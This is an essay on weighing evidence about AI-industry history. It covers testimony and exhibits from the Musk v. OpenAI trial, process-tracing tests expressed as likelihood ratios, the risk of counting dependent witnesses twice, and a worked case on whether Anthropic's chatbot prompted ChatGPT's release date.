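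Brockman's interest is the easiest to quantify. He testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion (Bloomberg Law, *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion*, 2026). That is a good reason to discount what he said in 2026 about his motives in 2017, but a much weaker reason to discount his journal, because he had no such stake when he wrote it.

Zilis is harder to assign to one side. She worked for Musk, later sat on OpenAI's board, and is the mother of four of his children. She also carried messages between the two sides, so some of what the founders "told Musk" went through her. An investigator needs evidence of both what the founders told her and what she told Musk.

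### What the jury decided

On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took two hours or less to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their finding was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day and dismissed the claims. She said that a "substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding.

The jurors never reached the question of whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language review of the case, explains that the verdict form first asked whether the charitable-trust claim was too late. If so, the jurors were to skip the questions about whether OpenAI had broken the trust. They handled the unjust enrichment claim the same way. The judge did not fill the gap with a long report on the facts and the law, which judges often write in trials without a binding jury and which can be very useful to historians. Bloomberg Law's *Musk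 v. Altman Fight Heads to Appeal With Core Claims Untested* points out that there was no long wait for a ruling.

People have quoted three of the judge's rulings as if each settled what happened in 2017. She was answering a different question each time.

| Ruling | Question she had to answer | What a historian can take from it |
|---|---|---|
| 2025: she refuses to halt the restructuring | Was Musk likely to win? | Whether a charitable trust existed was "a toss-up" on the evidence so far |
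| January 2026: she sends the case to trial | Could a reasonable jury side with Musk? | Brockman's notes allow a dishonest reading and perhaps an innocent one |
| May 2026: she dismisses the claims | Did Musk sue in time? | Musk's complaint was already too old when he sued |

Even the last finding is surprisingly hard to interpret. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives the deadlines for the three claims as August 2021, November 2021 and August 2022, and says the jurors found that any harm to Musk came before them. Gold and Delouya say the jurors found that Musk was aware of the conduct as early as 2021. A historian who wants to use the finding should check the verdict form and the judge's instructions to see whether the jurors had to decide when any harm occurred or what Musk knew.

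The jurors found that Musk's complaint came too late, which did not require them to decide whether it was justified. Both sides then claimed more than the jurors had decided. Musk wrote that the only question was when Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves by stealing a charity. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt said the verdict confirmed that the lawsuit was "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor".

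The verdict is therefore not proof that OpenAI kept its promises, or that it broke them. The dismissal also doesn't change how informative the exhibits are, and historians, who aren't bound by a limitation period, can read the emails and reach their own view of the merits. Nor is the result a sign of how strong the evidence was. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, quotes a colleague's observation that most legal analysts thought Musk's case weak. But they were making predictions about a lawsuit, which has special rules on what counts as a charitable trust, and a founder can break a moral promise without breaching a trust.

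The case may yet produce more evidence. Musk announced that he would appeal, and on 19 May his lawyers asked for a separate final judgment on the dismissed claims, which would let him appeal while the rest of the case continued. According to Mondaq's review, written after 10 August, the judge had not granted the request and Musk had not filed a notice of appeal. On 26 November, Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) reported only that he had said he would appeal. Some headlines about an appeal refer to another lawsuit, in which xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets about data centres. The trial set for 15 March 2027 in Texas is also a separate case, about competition between chatbots.

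In Oakland, Musk's antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims remain open. In July the judge appointed a retired federal judge to mediate them, as NDTV Profit's *Musk-Altman Judge Sends OpenAI Battle To Mediator* reports. If the parties settle, a court might never rule on what the founders promised.

### How a lawsuit shapes the evidence

Lawyers ask the other side for documents that bear on their claims, and Musk's lawyers wanted evidence about promises, money and control. They had little reason to ask for the ratings that test users gave to models with and without RLHF, or for a memo on how far behind Google's chatbot was. If such papers are missing from the Oakland exhibits, someone studying AI timelines through this case can't take that as evidence that they don't exist.

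Secrecy also limits the evidence. Conversations between clients and their lawyers normally stay private, so anyone studying a decision usually cannot see the legal advice behind it. Brockman's journal was under seal in January 2026, so the public knew only the parts that the judge and the two sides had quoted. Settlements can keep evidence from coming out at all. Apple was a defendant in the Texas case until September 2026, when it left under an agreement whose terms neither side disclosed.

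In the United States, lawyers also prepare their witnesses, usually by rehearsing likely questions and advising them to answer briefly and volunteer nothing. Lawyers may not tell anyone to lie, but a witness who has practised an answer several times will give it with more confidence, which is easily mistaken for a good memory. Witnesses also reread old documents to prepare. If a lawyer shows a founder a 2017 email a week before he testifies about it in 2026, his memory no longer confirms the email independently. During cross-examination, Musk complained to Savitt that his questions were "designed to trick me", and a witness who expects a trick will choose words defensively.

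The last problem is that people write messages differently when they expect strangers to read them. In the September 2017 call, Musk said that OpenAI "must tell the story and not lose moral high ground" as it changed its structure, so the founders were thinking about their reputations even in private. Brockman's journal seems much less guarded. It is full of half-finished thoughts and things he would hardly have wanted Musk to read. Since the trial, people at AI laboratories know that a lawyer may read their diaries aloud in court. Future investigators should expect fewer diaries like his, more telephone calls, and more emails written with outside readers in mind. They should therefore be slower to treat an internal message from 2026 as candid than one from 2017.

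### Two books and one set of screenshots

Journalists can learn what documents leave out by interviewing the people who wrote them. Two books on OpenAI came out in May 2025. For *The Optimist*, Keach Hagey of the *Wall Street Journal* conducted more than 250 interviews, including some with Altman. For *Empire of AI*, Karen Hao conducted about 300 interviews, many with current and former OpenAI staff, and drew on internal documents. OpenAI did not cooperate with her.

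The difference in access affects what each could learn. Hagey could put accusations to Altman and hear his side, though a subject who grants interviews hopes to influence the result. Hao was less exposed to that influence, but people who talk to a journalist against their employer's wishes are more likely than their colleagues to have a grievance.

Both authors cover the board's dismissal of Altman in November 2023, whose causes people still dispute. They describe how Sutskever and Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, took complaints about him to the independent directors. One complaint was about safety reviews. In an extract from her book that the *Wall Street Journal* ran in March 2025, Hagey described a screenshot in which Altman told Murati that the company's lawyers had said a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need to go before the safety board. When Murati checked, OpenAI's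 top lawyer denied saying this.

Murati told a similar story in a sworn video deposition heard in court in May 2026. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* that she answered "no" when asked whether Altman had been telling her the truth. The directors who fired Altman, including Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, also testified about their decision.

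Most of the information about the safety review comes from Murati and the messages she kept, so the two books, Sutskever's complaint, the directors' evidence and the deposition are not fully independent confirmations. Sutskever testified in 2025 that most of the screenshots in his memo to the directors had come from her. Murati also now runs a competing company, Thinking Machines Lab.

The messages make the story credible. If the screenshot is genuine, it is strong evidence of what Altman wrote, and the lawyer's reply is good evidence that the lawyer had not approved the shortcut. Murati saw both messages firsthand. Neither she nor the two authors could observe whether Altman lied or misunderstood an earlier conversation.

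For any disputed episode in such a book, it helps to trace each statement through the endnotes to its origin, which may be a document the author saw, a named person who was in the room, or an unnamed person who may have heard about it later. Two books count as two sources only where these origins differ. The same applies to news reports. Goldman's article on the verdict takes the court's ruling from CNBC and the lawyer's comment on an appeal from Reuters, so the three outlets are not three independent sources for either.

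### Checking memory against paper

Honest people with no stake in a lawsuit also get things wrong, so their recollections should be checked against records where possible. Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy when it made its grant to OpenAI, has spoken about the grant from memory in an interview, but Open Philanthropy's own grant page lists the date as March 2017. A speaker who gives another year may have made a slip, or may be thinking of when the discussions began, which matters if the grant is accused of influencing something in late 2016. A grant page is good evidence of when the funder made the award, but poor evidence of when its staff made up their minds.

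People find it harder to recall an argument than a date. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, warned in the dispute over RLHF that he might be misremembering what Paul Christiano, one of the method's inventors, had argued. The warning is worth taking literally, because people easily remember an opponent's view as simpler or more extreme than it was, especially once events seem to have refuted it. Christiano wrote a great deal in public in those years, and that writing is a better source for what he expected of RLHF. Habryka's recollection is better evidence of how critics understood Christiano, which matters if the question is why they did not object more loudly.

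Even notes made on the day have limited precision. Gold and Delouya put the Oakland jury's deliberations at about 90 minutes, and AP put them at two hours. The difference doesn't matter here, but a similar error could reverse the answer in a dispute over which of two laboratories had an idea first.

### Turning doubt into a smaller number

It is better to express doubt about a witness through a likelihood ratio than to call her "somewhat unreliable", which is hard to combine with other evidence. The ratio is how likely the source would be to produce the same words if the claim were true, divided by how likely she would be to produce them if it were false. The second probability should reflect every reason for doubt, including a stake in the outcome, bad memory, coaching and copying.

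Suppose the claim is that OpenAI would not have launched a chatbot in 2022 without RLHF. A researcher who worked on RLHF recalls in 2026 that managers refused to launch without it. Assuming her account depends on what happened, we might put the probability of hearing it at 80% if the claim is true and 8% if it is false. That likelihood ratio of 10 would move someone from even odds to a probability of about 91%.

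But she is proud of her work, and four years have passed. Suppose we think there is a 30% chance that her story does not depend on what happened, and that in this case she would be 80% likely to tell it either way. The two probabilities become:

- if the claim is true, 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.80
- if the claim is false, 0.7 × 0.08 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.296

A fairly modest doubt of 30% reduces the ratio from 10 to about 2.7 and the probability from 91% to 73%, so the evidence loses most of its force. A more dramatic story would not restore it. Even if a truthful witness could never have given this account unless the claim were true, the same doubt would limit the ratio to at most 0.80/0.24, or about 3.3.

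Evidence carries more weight when the source had little reason to invent it, so a damaging admission in a diary can be stronger evidence than a confident answer in court. Suppose that in a private message from 2022, a manager admitted with embarrassment that the launch depended on the safety team. We might keep the same 30% doubt but think that a manager writing regardless of the facts would be only 5% likely to make this admission. The likelihood ratio is then 0.575/0.071, or about 8.

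If a colleague tells the researcher's story because he heard it from her, his account adds little evidence. Once we have her account, his is about equally likely whether the claim is true or false, so his ratio is close to 1. The combined ratio therefore stays at about 2.7 instead of rising to 7.3 (2.7 × 2.7).

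## Process tracing: four tests and how much each proves

A trustworthy document may still prove very little. An authentic email showing that a laboratory's managers were delighted to receive a grant is weak evidence that the grant changed what they did, because they would have been delighted even if it hadn't. So after deciding how far to trust a source, an investigator still has to ask how well the evidence distinguishes the claim from rival explanations.

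The political scientist Stephen Van Evera sorted such evidence into four tests in 1997. Collier, adapting a version by Andrew Bennett, classifies the tests by whether passing is necessary for accepting a claim and whether it is sufficient. The table uses invented evidence to illustrate them for the claim that OpenAI would have done less research in 2017 without the grant it received from Open Philanthropy that March.

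| Test | Must a true claim pass? | Is passing enough to accept the claim? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | No | No | OpenAI's research staff grew faster in the year after the award than in the year before |
| Hoop | Yes | No | Just before the award, OpenAI was putting off research because it could not afford it |
| Smoking gun | No | Yes | In February 2017 a manager wrote that OpenAI would drop a project unless Open Philanthropy paid, because every other donor had refused |
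| Doubly decisive | Yes | Yes | OpenAI drew up budgets with and without the grant, counting all the money it could raise elsewhere, and the one without it contained less research |

A claim has to pass a hoop test to stay in contention, but false claims can pass it too. Passing a smoking gun test is much stronger evidence, while failing one proves little. Someone standing over a body with a smoking gun is very probably the killer, but most killers are never seen like that, so the absence of such evidence doesn't clear a suspect. Doubly decisive evidence is rare because few organisations write down what they would do in a future they hope to avoid. If OpenAI never drew up the second budget, nobody can run the test.

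Collier warns against treating the categories as rigid, because the same evidence can fall into different ones depending on what the investigator already knows. For example, faster hiring is a straw-in-the-wind test for an outsider, but it is closer to a hoop test for someone who knows that OpenAI planned to spend the whole grant on new researchers.

The date of the evidence also matters. Brockman wrote that more dollars would not make OpenAI move faster, which looks like a failed hoop test. But he wrote this eight months after the grant, and the grant itself may have ended a shortage of money, so the test requires a record from before March.

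### Hard hoops and easy guns

Textbooks usually say that passing a hoop test or failing a smoking-gun test proves little. Mahoney (2012) argues in *The Logic of Process Tracing Tests in the Social Sciences* that how much each result proves depends on how common the evidence is.

His examples come from Jean Drèze and Amartya Sen's work on the Indian state of Kerala. They argued that women there had unusually high status. If so, women should also have been relatively likely to read and to live long, and they were. Few poor regions did well on both measures, so the claim passed a hard hoop test, which gives it real support. Drèze and Sen also considered whether people in Kerala ate too little. Widespread severe undernutrition would have been a smoking gun for that claim. Severe undernutrition was common elsewhere in India, so its relative rarity in Kerala counts heavily against the claim.

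In the OpenAI example, a shortage of money is an easy hoop, because research organisations are often short of money. A harder hoop is that no other donor would have filled the gap, which would be a more unusual finding because OpenAI had rich backers. The absence of a smoking gun would count for more if OpenAI's managers had routinely written down which donor made each project possible.

Mahoney also explains how to test the causal connection itself, which nobody can observe directly. The investigator looks for a step between the supposed cause and the outcome. If the outcome could not have happened without the step, and the step could not have happened without the cause, then the cause was necessary for the outcome. Mahoney applies this smoking-gun test to Kerala, arguing that women's high status depended on their education, which depended on the state's public policy.

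The hoop version uses a step that was enough to bring about the outcome. A necessary cause of the outcome must also be necessary for that step. The sociologist Theda Skocpol argued that France could not have had a peasant revolution in 1789 without close-knit villages. Revolts against the landlords' privileges were enough to produce a peasant revolution, so her claim could be true only if the revolts needed close-knit villages. She found that village assemblies and organisations had made the revolts possible.

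This reasoning is easy to misuse. In the case of Billy and his two doctors, Billy needed Tuesday's doctor to hold back only because Monday's doctor had already treated him. The investigator therefore has to check that the step would still have been necessary without the cause. Suppose OpenAI trained a model on computers that it could not have bought without the grant. The model depended on the grant only if OpenAI also could not have rented computers without it.

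### The tests as likelihood ratios

No real evidence is perfectly necessary or sufficient. A true claim sometimes fails a hoop test because a record is wrong, and a manager may exaggerate in an email to frighten a donor into paying. It is more accurate to give each test a likelihood ratio, as with the witnesses earlier. Bayes' rule then shows how far the evidence should move us:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

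Suppose we start with odds of 1 to 2, a probability of 33%, that the grant increased OpenAI's research. If the claim is true, we think there is a 95% chance that OpenAI was short of money before the award. If it is false, we put the chance at 60%, because OpenAI might have been short of money and found another donor. If we then learn that OpenAI was short of money, we multiply 1/2 by 0.95/0.60. The new odds are 0.79 to 1, a probability of 44%.

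If we learn that it was not short, we use the probabilities of failing the test, which are 5% if the claim is true and 40% if it is false. Multiplying 1/2 by 0.05/0.40 gives odds of 0.0625 to 1, or a probability of about 6%. So failing the hoop test nearly rules out the claim, while passing it raises the probability only a little.

For the smoking gun test, suppose we would find the manager's email 30% of the time if the claim is true and 2% of the time if it is false. Finding it multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 15, bringing them to 7.5 to 1, a probability of 88%. Not finding it multiplies the odds by 0.70/0.98, which lowers the probability to 26%.

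| Test | Chance of passing if the claim is true | If it is false | Probability after passing (from 33%) | After failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 45% | 40% | 27% |
| Hoop: OpenAI was short of money | 95% | 60% | 44% | 6% |
| Harder hoop: no other donor would have paid | 95% | 20% | 70% | 3% |
| Smoking gun: the manager's email | 30% | 2% | 88% | 26% |
| Smoking gun where managers recorded everything | 80% | 2% | 95% | 9% |
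| Doubly decisive | 95% | 2% | 96% | 2% |

The third and fifth rows illustrate Mahoney's point numerically. A harder hoop test raises the probability after a pass from 44% to 70%, and better record-keeping makes the missing email much stronger evidence against the hypothesis.

The 30% chance of finding the email must account for the chance that it survives and that the investigator gets to see it. If she can search only a tenth of the places where it might be, the two probabilities fall to 3% and 0.2%. Finding the email would still raise the probability as much as before, but failing to find it would lower the probability only from 33.3% to 32.7%. "There is no record of it" is therefore a poor defence when little has been searched.

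She should also expect not to find the email. If she starts at 33%, even a full search has only about an 11% chance of finding it. An investigator who feels sure that the next box of documents will support her claim should already have given that claim a higher probability.

When test results are independent, we can multiply their ratios. Passing the hoop test and then finding the smoking gun raises the probability from 33% to 92%. Passing the hoop test but not finding the smoking gun raises it only to 36%. Weak evidence can also add up, as Mahoney notes. Five independent straws in the wind, each as good as the one in the table, would raise the probability to 68%.

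Sometimes we can't tell whether a claim passed a test. Suppose an ambiguous budget from February 2017 leaves us 70% confident that OpenAI was not short of money. The claim's probability is then 70% of its probability after failing plus 30% of its probability after passing, or about 17%.

### Six pieces of evidence about a tax

Researchers who use this logic rarely write down the numbers. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, wrote them down for a case that Fairfield had already studied with the four tests. In 2005 Chile abolished a tax break for shareholders in the richest 0.5% of the population. The right-wing opposition, which held a majority in the senate, had long defended the tax break. During that year's presidential campaign, the opposition's candidate attacked the government over inequality, and President Ricardo Lagos challenged him to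 help abolish it. The opposition then voted to abolish it. Fairfield had concluded that Lagos's challenge caused the reform, because the opposition would have lost votes by refusing.

In the new analysis, Fairfield and Charman compared this explanation with three rivals. Chile's institutions might have encouraged the parties to compromise. The opposition might have followed the interests of the average voter. Or its wealthy supporters might have stopped caring, since fewer of their shares still qualified. Fairfield and Charman then estimated how likely each of six pieces of evidence would be under each explanation. Three of the six follow.

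| Evidence | Lagos's challenge | Habit of compromise | Average voter | Supporters stopped caring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments had repeatedly dropped the idea because the right resisted | 20% | 0.02% | 0.02% | 10% |
| Lagos and a finance official said the challenge had forced the right to agree | 60% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| A right-wing deputy said his side gave way "so as not to harm the presidential option" | 5% | 0.005% | 0.006% | 0.005% |

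The deputy's remark is the smoking gun. It was embarrassing to admit, so Fairfield and Charman considered the remark unlikely even if Lagos's challenge had worked, but roughly a thousand times less likely otherwise. Another deputy on the right said only that the candidate had agreed with the proposal. Fairfield and Charman left this out of the calculation because they would have expected it under any of the four explanations.

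Writing out the rival explanations changed how much each piece of evidence counted. In her earlier study, Fairfield treated the government's account as strong support and the failed attempts at reform as weak support. In the new analysis, the government's account was the least informative of the six pieces, because ministers had a motive to flatter themselves. The failed attempts became very strong evidence against two of the rival explanations, though they hardly counted against the idea that wealthy supporters had stopped caring.

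Fairfield and Charman tried three sets of starting probabilities, including one for a very sceptical reader who thought each rival explanation 100,000 times as likely as Fairfield's. All three ended close to certainty that Fairfield was right. But this result depends on some very large likelihood ratios. When Fairfield and Charman cut most of them by a factor of 50, a reader who started at odds of about 11,000 to 1 against Fairfield's explanation would end up undecided between it and the average-voter theory. The sceptical reader, who started at 100,000 to 1 against, would still think the average-voter theory about nine times as likely.

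### Graphs and programme evaluation

*Qualitative Inference from Causal Models* (Humphreys and Jacobs, 2017) uses causal graphs for a separate problem, choosing which evidence to collect. In these graphs, an arrow runs from each cause to whatever it directly affects. Investigators can then apply simple rules to check whether a new fact could still be informative, given what they already know. If the grant could affect research only by paying for staff, and we know exactly how many staff OpenAI had, confirming that the money arrived won't help us predict how much research OpenAI did.

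The graphs also show why useful evidence often lies outside the chain of events. If a car with petrol will start when someone turns the key, we can find out whether turning the key would start it by checking whether it has petrol. Similarly, whether the grant increased OpenAI's research depends largely on how much other money was available. An investigator who follows the grant from the bank account to the payroll may never check those other funds.

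The conclusions an investigator draws from a causal graph depend on which arrows it includes. For example, the grant may have reassured other donors and led them to give more. If so, an investigator who leaves out the arrow from the grant to the other donations will treat those donations as a rival explanation for OpenAI's growth, when they were partly an effect of the grant.

Evaluators of aid and education programmes meet the same difficulty. A small loan may help a business because of the money itself, because the lender also gives advice, or because other lenders take the loan as a sign of quality. Unlike historians, evaluators can choose their tests before a programme begins and ask its managers to keep the necessary records. A funder of AI safety research could do this by asking each applicant to write down, before the funding decision, what it would do without the money. Applicants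 would have a reason to exaggerate how much they need the money, so the funder would want to check their answers against what rejected applicants went on to do.

Working out numbers for every document in a large case would take far too long, so a practical compromise is to do it only for the few pieces of evidence that matter most.

### Where the probabilities come from

Critics object that researchers make the probabilities up. Nobody has a sample of laboratories large enough to calculate how often a manager writes a particular email, and a figure of 88% looks much more exact than the guesses behind it. Errors in the smallest guesses distort the result most. In the grant example, raising the chance of finding the email when the claim is false from 2% to 10% lowers the final probability from 88% to 60%, while reducing it to 0.5% raises the final probability to 97%.

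Fairfield and Charman concede that people are bad at judging tiny probabilities. They first estimated how likely each piece of evidence was under the explanation that fitted it best, and then how many times less likely it was under the others. To keep these estimates consistent, they expressed the ratios in decibels, a scale on which a ratio of 1,000 is 30 decibels, roughly the difference in loudness between a quiet bedroom and an ordinary conversation. The estimates are still guesses, though the scale may make them more consistent.

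People who weigh evidence in words are guessing too, and numbers let others see where they disagree. Someone who moves from 33% to 95% after reading one email has implicitly treated that email as 38 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. If he can't defend a ratio that large, he should lower his estimate. Reporting a range also helps. "Between 60% and 97%, depending on how often managers exaggerate to donors" reflects the uncertainty better than "88%" does, and it shows what the next researcher needs to find out.

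In *Updating Bayesian(s)* (2020), Zaks argued more broadly that advocates of the method had not given clear and complete instructions for using it, and had neglected its limitations and how researchers' unnoticed mistakes affect the conclusions. Bennett, Fairfield and Andrew Charman replied that she had misunderstood several points. In *Return to the Scene of the Crime* (2022), Zaks took a simpler approach, asking whether a reasonable scholar could follow the published advice through even the most straightforward case.

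The Chilean study gives her some support. The order in which a researcher considers evidence should not affect the result, so Fairfield and Charman repeated their analysis in a different order. For some explanations, the two versions at first disagreed by several orders of magnitude, and they adjusted both sets of estimates until the results matched. The check caught an inconsistency that an analysis in words would probably have hidden. But two specialists had produced that inconsistency with only six pieces of evidence, and agreement reached by adjusting both sets of estimates is less reassuring than agreement at the first attempt.

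### Two witnesses with one source

Counting the same evidence twice is probably the easiest mistake. Suppose two former OpenAI employees each recall that managers would have cancelled a project without the grant. We think each would be 60% likely to say this if the claim is true and 15% likely if it is false, a likelihood ratio of 4. Starting again from odds of 1 to 2, a careless investigator multiplies by 4 twice, gets odds of 8 to 1 and reports a probability of 89%.

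Then she discovers that both employees heard the story from the same finance manager. The correct rule is:

probability of both statements = probability of the first × probability of the second, given the first

Because the second statement is copied from the first, its ratio is close to 1, so the odds stay at about 2 to 1 and the probability at about 67%. If a third employee had heard the same story and repeated it, the careless method would give 97%, even though all the information came from one person.

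Witnesses are often only partly dependent. Perhaps the second employee heard the story from the manager but also saw some of the budget. If she is 90% likely to repeat the story when it is true and 60% likely when it is false, her likelihood ratio is 1.5 and the probability that the story is true rises to 75%. To estimate the 60%, the investigator has to imagine that the story is false and that the first employee told it anyway, then judge how likely the second employee would be to repeat it.

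Fairfield and Charman dealt with this by treating linked statements as one piece of evidence. They combined the accounts of Lagos and his finance official, who would have discussed the reform with each other, and gave little extra weight to a presidential adviser who said much the same. They also combined three articles from one newspaper. This is sensible, but it requires knowing who talked to whom, and researchers studying a small industry full of former colleagues often won't know that.

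### The rival that nobody wrote down

A likelihood ratio also goes wrong when "the claim is false" covers several different situations. The grant could have made no difference because OpenAI already had all the money it could use, or because OpenAI was short of money but another donor would have paid.

Suppose the investigator finds a less revealing email than the one in the table. A manager writes, "Now that the grant is here, we can finally afford the computers." The investigator thinks she had a 30% chance of finding such an email if the claim is true and a 0.5% chance if OpenAI already had plenty of money. That ratio of 60 would raise the probability of the claim from 33% to 97%.

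But if another donor had been waiting, the manager could easily have written the same words, because the grant was still the money that arrived. The chance of finding the email would then also be about 30%. The hoop test assumed that OpenAI was short of money in 60% of the cases where the claim is false, so the chance of finding the email when the claim is false is really about 18% (0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 0.5%). The ratio falls from 60 to 1.6, and the probability rises only to 45%, because she has learned little more than that OpenAI was short of money.

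The remedy is to write out each rival explanation and estimate the probabilities separately, as Fairfield and Charman did. This doesn't guard against an explanation the analyst never thought of. Fairfield and Charman also assumed that only one of their four explanations could be true, though they accepted that Lagos's challenge might have succeeded partly because wealthy supporters had stopped caring. Testing that would have required a fifth explanation combining the two.

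### A path travelled

Even complete records of every step between a cause and an outcome would not show whether the outcome would have happened without that cause. Suppose invoices, emails and payroll records prove that the grant paid for ten researchers, and that those ten wrote an important paper. We would know how the grant led to the paper, but not whether OpenAI would have hired the same people with someone else's money. *Process tracing with Bayesian updating*, a guide from the development research institute IIED, says that the method can explain how a cause produced an effect but "cannot estimate the net effect of an intervention".

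Tracing the steps from an action to a harm can even make a helpful action look harmful. Humphreys and Jacobs imagine two expert stone-throwers aiming at a bottle, with A's stone normally arriving just before B's. Suppose that one time in ten, A's stone knocks B's off course and both miss. A then breaks the bottle nine times out of ten, but without A, B would break it every time. A's throwing therefore makes the bottle less likely to break, even though A is usually the one who breaks it. A cautious AI laboratory could be in the same position if it were usually the first to release a risky product but sometimes persuaded its rivals not to release one. Someone who traced only the releases would blame the laboratory for a risk it had reduced.

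The four tests can help answer the but-for question if the evidence is about what other people would have done. This is why the manager's email about donors who had refused to pay was a smoking gun and the email about finally affording the computers was not. For the grant, the other donors may therefore hold the most useful records.

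## A worked case: did Anthropic's existence bring ChatGPT forward?

In mid-November 2022, people at OpenAI heard rumours that Anthropic was building a chatbot. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later, and several people who worked there have since told journalists that it hurried because of the rumours. If they are right, Anthropic helped start the kind of race its founders feared, just by having a chatbot that it had decided not to release.

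The claim to test is that, without Anthropic, OpenAI would have released ChatGPT at least three months later than it did, so no earlier than the end of February 2023.

"Without Anthropic" could mean that its founders never left OpenAI. *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 profile in TIME, reports that Amodei resigned with six senior colleagues and that seven more OpenAI staff soon joined them. Had they all stayed, they might have built a chatbot sooner or persuaded Altman not to release it, and we could not learn which from any record. It is easier to test a narrower contrast, in which the group leaves OpenAI as it did but never builds a chatbot. OpenAI then reaches November 2022 with the same models and staff, but hears no rumour of an Anthropic chatbot.

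OpenAI's leaders may have had other reasons for choosing November. They may have wanted user feedback before releasing GPT-4, feared Google or some other company, or seen ChatGPT as a minor preview they could release at any time. These motives can overlap, since OpenAI could have wanted feedback all year and still have picked November because of Anthropic. We can make the explanations mutually exclusive by asking which one determined the date.

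Even if the rumour about Anthropic's chatbot set the launch date, the claim is false if OpenAI would otherwise have launched in January. So we need to estimate both the chance that the rumour set the date and the chance that OpenAI would otherwise have waited until at least the end of February.

### Setting the tests

The tests below concern what determined ChatGPT's release date. Nobody who has followed the story can choose the numbers for these tests in complete ignorance, because they already know roughly what the records contain. But writing the numbers down before checking the records makes them harder to adjust later.

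| Test | Chance of passing if Anthropic's chatbot set the date | If something else did |
|---|---|---|
| Hoop: OpenAI's leaders knew about the chatbot | 95% | 85% |
| Hoop: they heard the news before they set the date | 95% | 60% |
| Hoop: they could have held ChatGPT back | 95% | 80% |
| People who were there give Anthropic as the reason | 70% | 20% |
| Smoking gun: a public message from November 2022 gives Anthropic as the reason | 5% | 0.25% |

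OpenAI's leaders would probably have known about the chatbot whether or not it influenced them, because the two companies were in the same city and many of their employees had worked together, so passing the first test proves very little. The second test is harder to pass by chance, because the news could easily have arrived after the decision. Most software releases can be delayed, but a contract or a partner's plans might have committed OpenAI to November.

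The 20% for witnesses allows for staff who never learned why their managers were in a hurry and had to guess. They may have guessed a feud with former colleagues because it makes a good story. The 5% for the smoking gun is based on about a 50% chance that someone wrote the reason down, and on the public being able to see perhaps a tenth of the relevant messages.

### What the records contain

Anthropic had a working assistant months before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Its researchers published a paper that April on using RLHF to train a "helpful and harmless" assistant. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (8 March 2023) states that the company trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. Perrigo dates the end of training to the summer. Anthropic may have trained an early version in the spring and a better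 one a few months later, but either date is well before November.

Amodei has explained the decision several times. On a podcast that NDTV reported on in February 2026, he said that Anthropic had worried about setting off an arms race. This explanation makes his company look good, but the decision is well documented, and Anthropic probably gave up the lead in consumer chatbots by making it. Amodei also said that "a couple of other companies could see the power of the models". That might mean OpenAI knew about Claude, or only that it had similar models of its own, so it is weak evidence for the first test. The April paper is better evidence, because OpenAI's researchers are very unlikely to have missed a paper by their former colleagues on a method they were using themselves.

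The paper also raises a difficulty for the claim. If OpenAI had known since April that Anthropic had an assistant, and had not rushed to release its own, the assistant's existence alone didn't set ChatGPT's release date. Something must have changed in November, most likely the arrival of a rumour that Anthropic was about to launch.

The fullest account of that month is a Reuters investigation from June 2026, reprinted as The Indian Express' *Anthropic v. OpenAI*. Four unnamed people told the reporters that OpenAI had been working on a "super-assistant", while its co-founder John Schulman separately worked on a chat interface. OpenAI officials considered launching the assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023. After the rumours arrived, Altman told staff to get a chatbot ready as fast as possible. One of the four recalled the instruction as "we got to ship this in two weeks".

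Journalists had told parts of this story before. In February 2023 Kevin Roose reported in the *New York Times* that OpenAI's executives had suddenly ordered a chatbot in mid-November 2022. Some of them worried that rivals would upstage them before GPT-4 was ready, and they also hoped that users' feedback would help them improve it. Roose did not name Anthropic, but Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel did in the *Atlantic* in November 2023, describing rumours inside OpenAI about Anthropic's chatbot and an order to launch within weeks. Their article drew on interviews with ten current and former employees, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Saga at OpenAI*.

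The three accounts may share sources, so we can't count them as independent confirmations. OpenAI had only a few hundred employees in 2022, the sources are anonymous, and the same people may have spoken to all three groups of reporters. The 2026 version also calls for caution because by then Anthropic had become OpenAI's main competitor and both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, so former staff might easily have remembered "rivals" as "Anthropic". This can't be the whole explanation, though, because Hao and Warzel's sources named Anthropic in 2023, when it was a much smaller company.

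The accounts agree that OpenAI's management made the decision, and Reuters' sources say it was Altman. The board seems to have played no part. Shivon Zilis, a director at the time, testified in May 2026 that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). That nobody told the directors could mean the decision was rushed, or that managers thought the launch too small to mention.

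There is good evidence that they did think the launch was small. On the eve of it, Brockman predicted "no more than one tweet thread with 5k likes", according to a *New York Times* report quoted in New Savanna's *Cage match in Valley 2* (2023). The *Atlantic* article, in a passage reproduced on Simon Willison's blog (Willison, 2023), reports that many employees didn't notice the launch, including some who worked on safety. Some who knew about it bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but it reached a million users in five days.

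These low expectations fit the "minor preview" explanation and count slightly against the claim, because a company that expects hardly anyone to notice its product has little reason to rush it out before a rival's. But if managers needed no particular reason to launch, their two-week deadline is left unexplained. Altman may also have expected more from ChatGPT than Brockman did.

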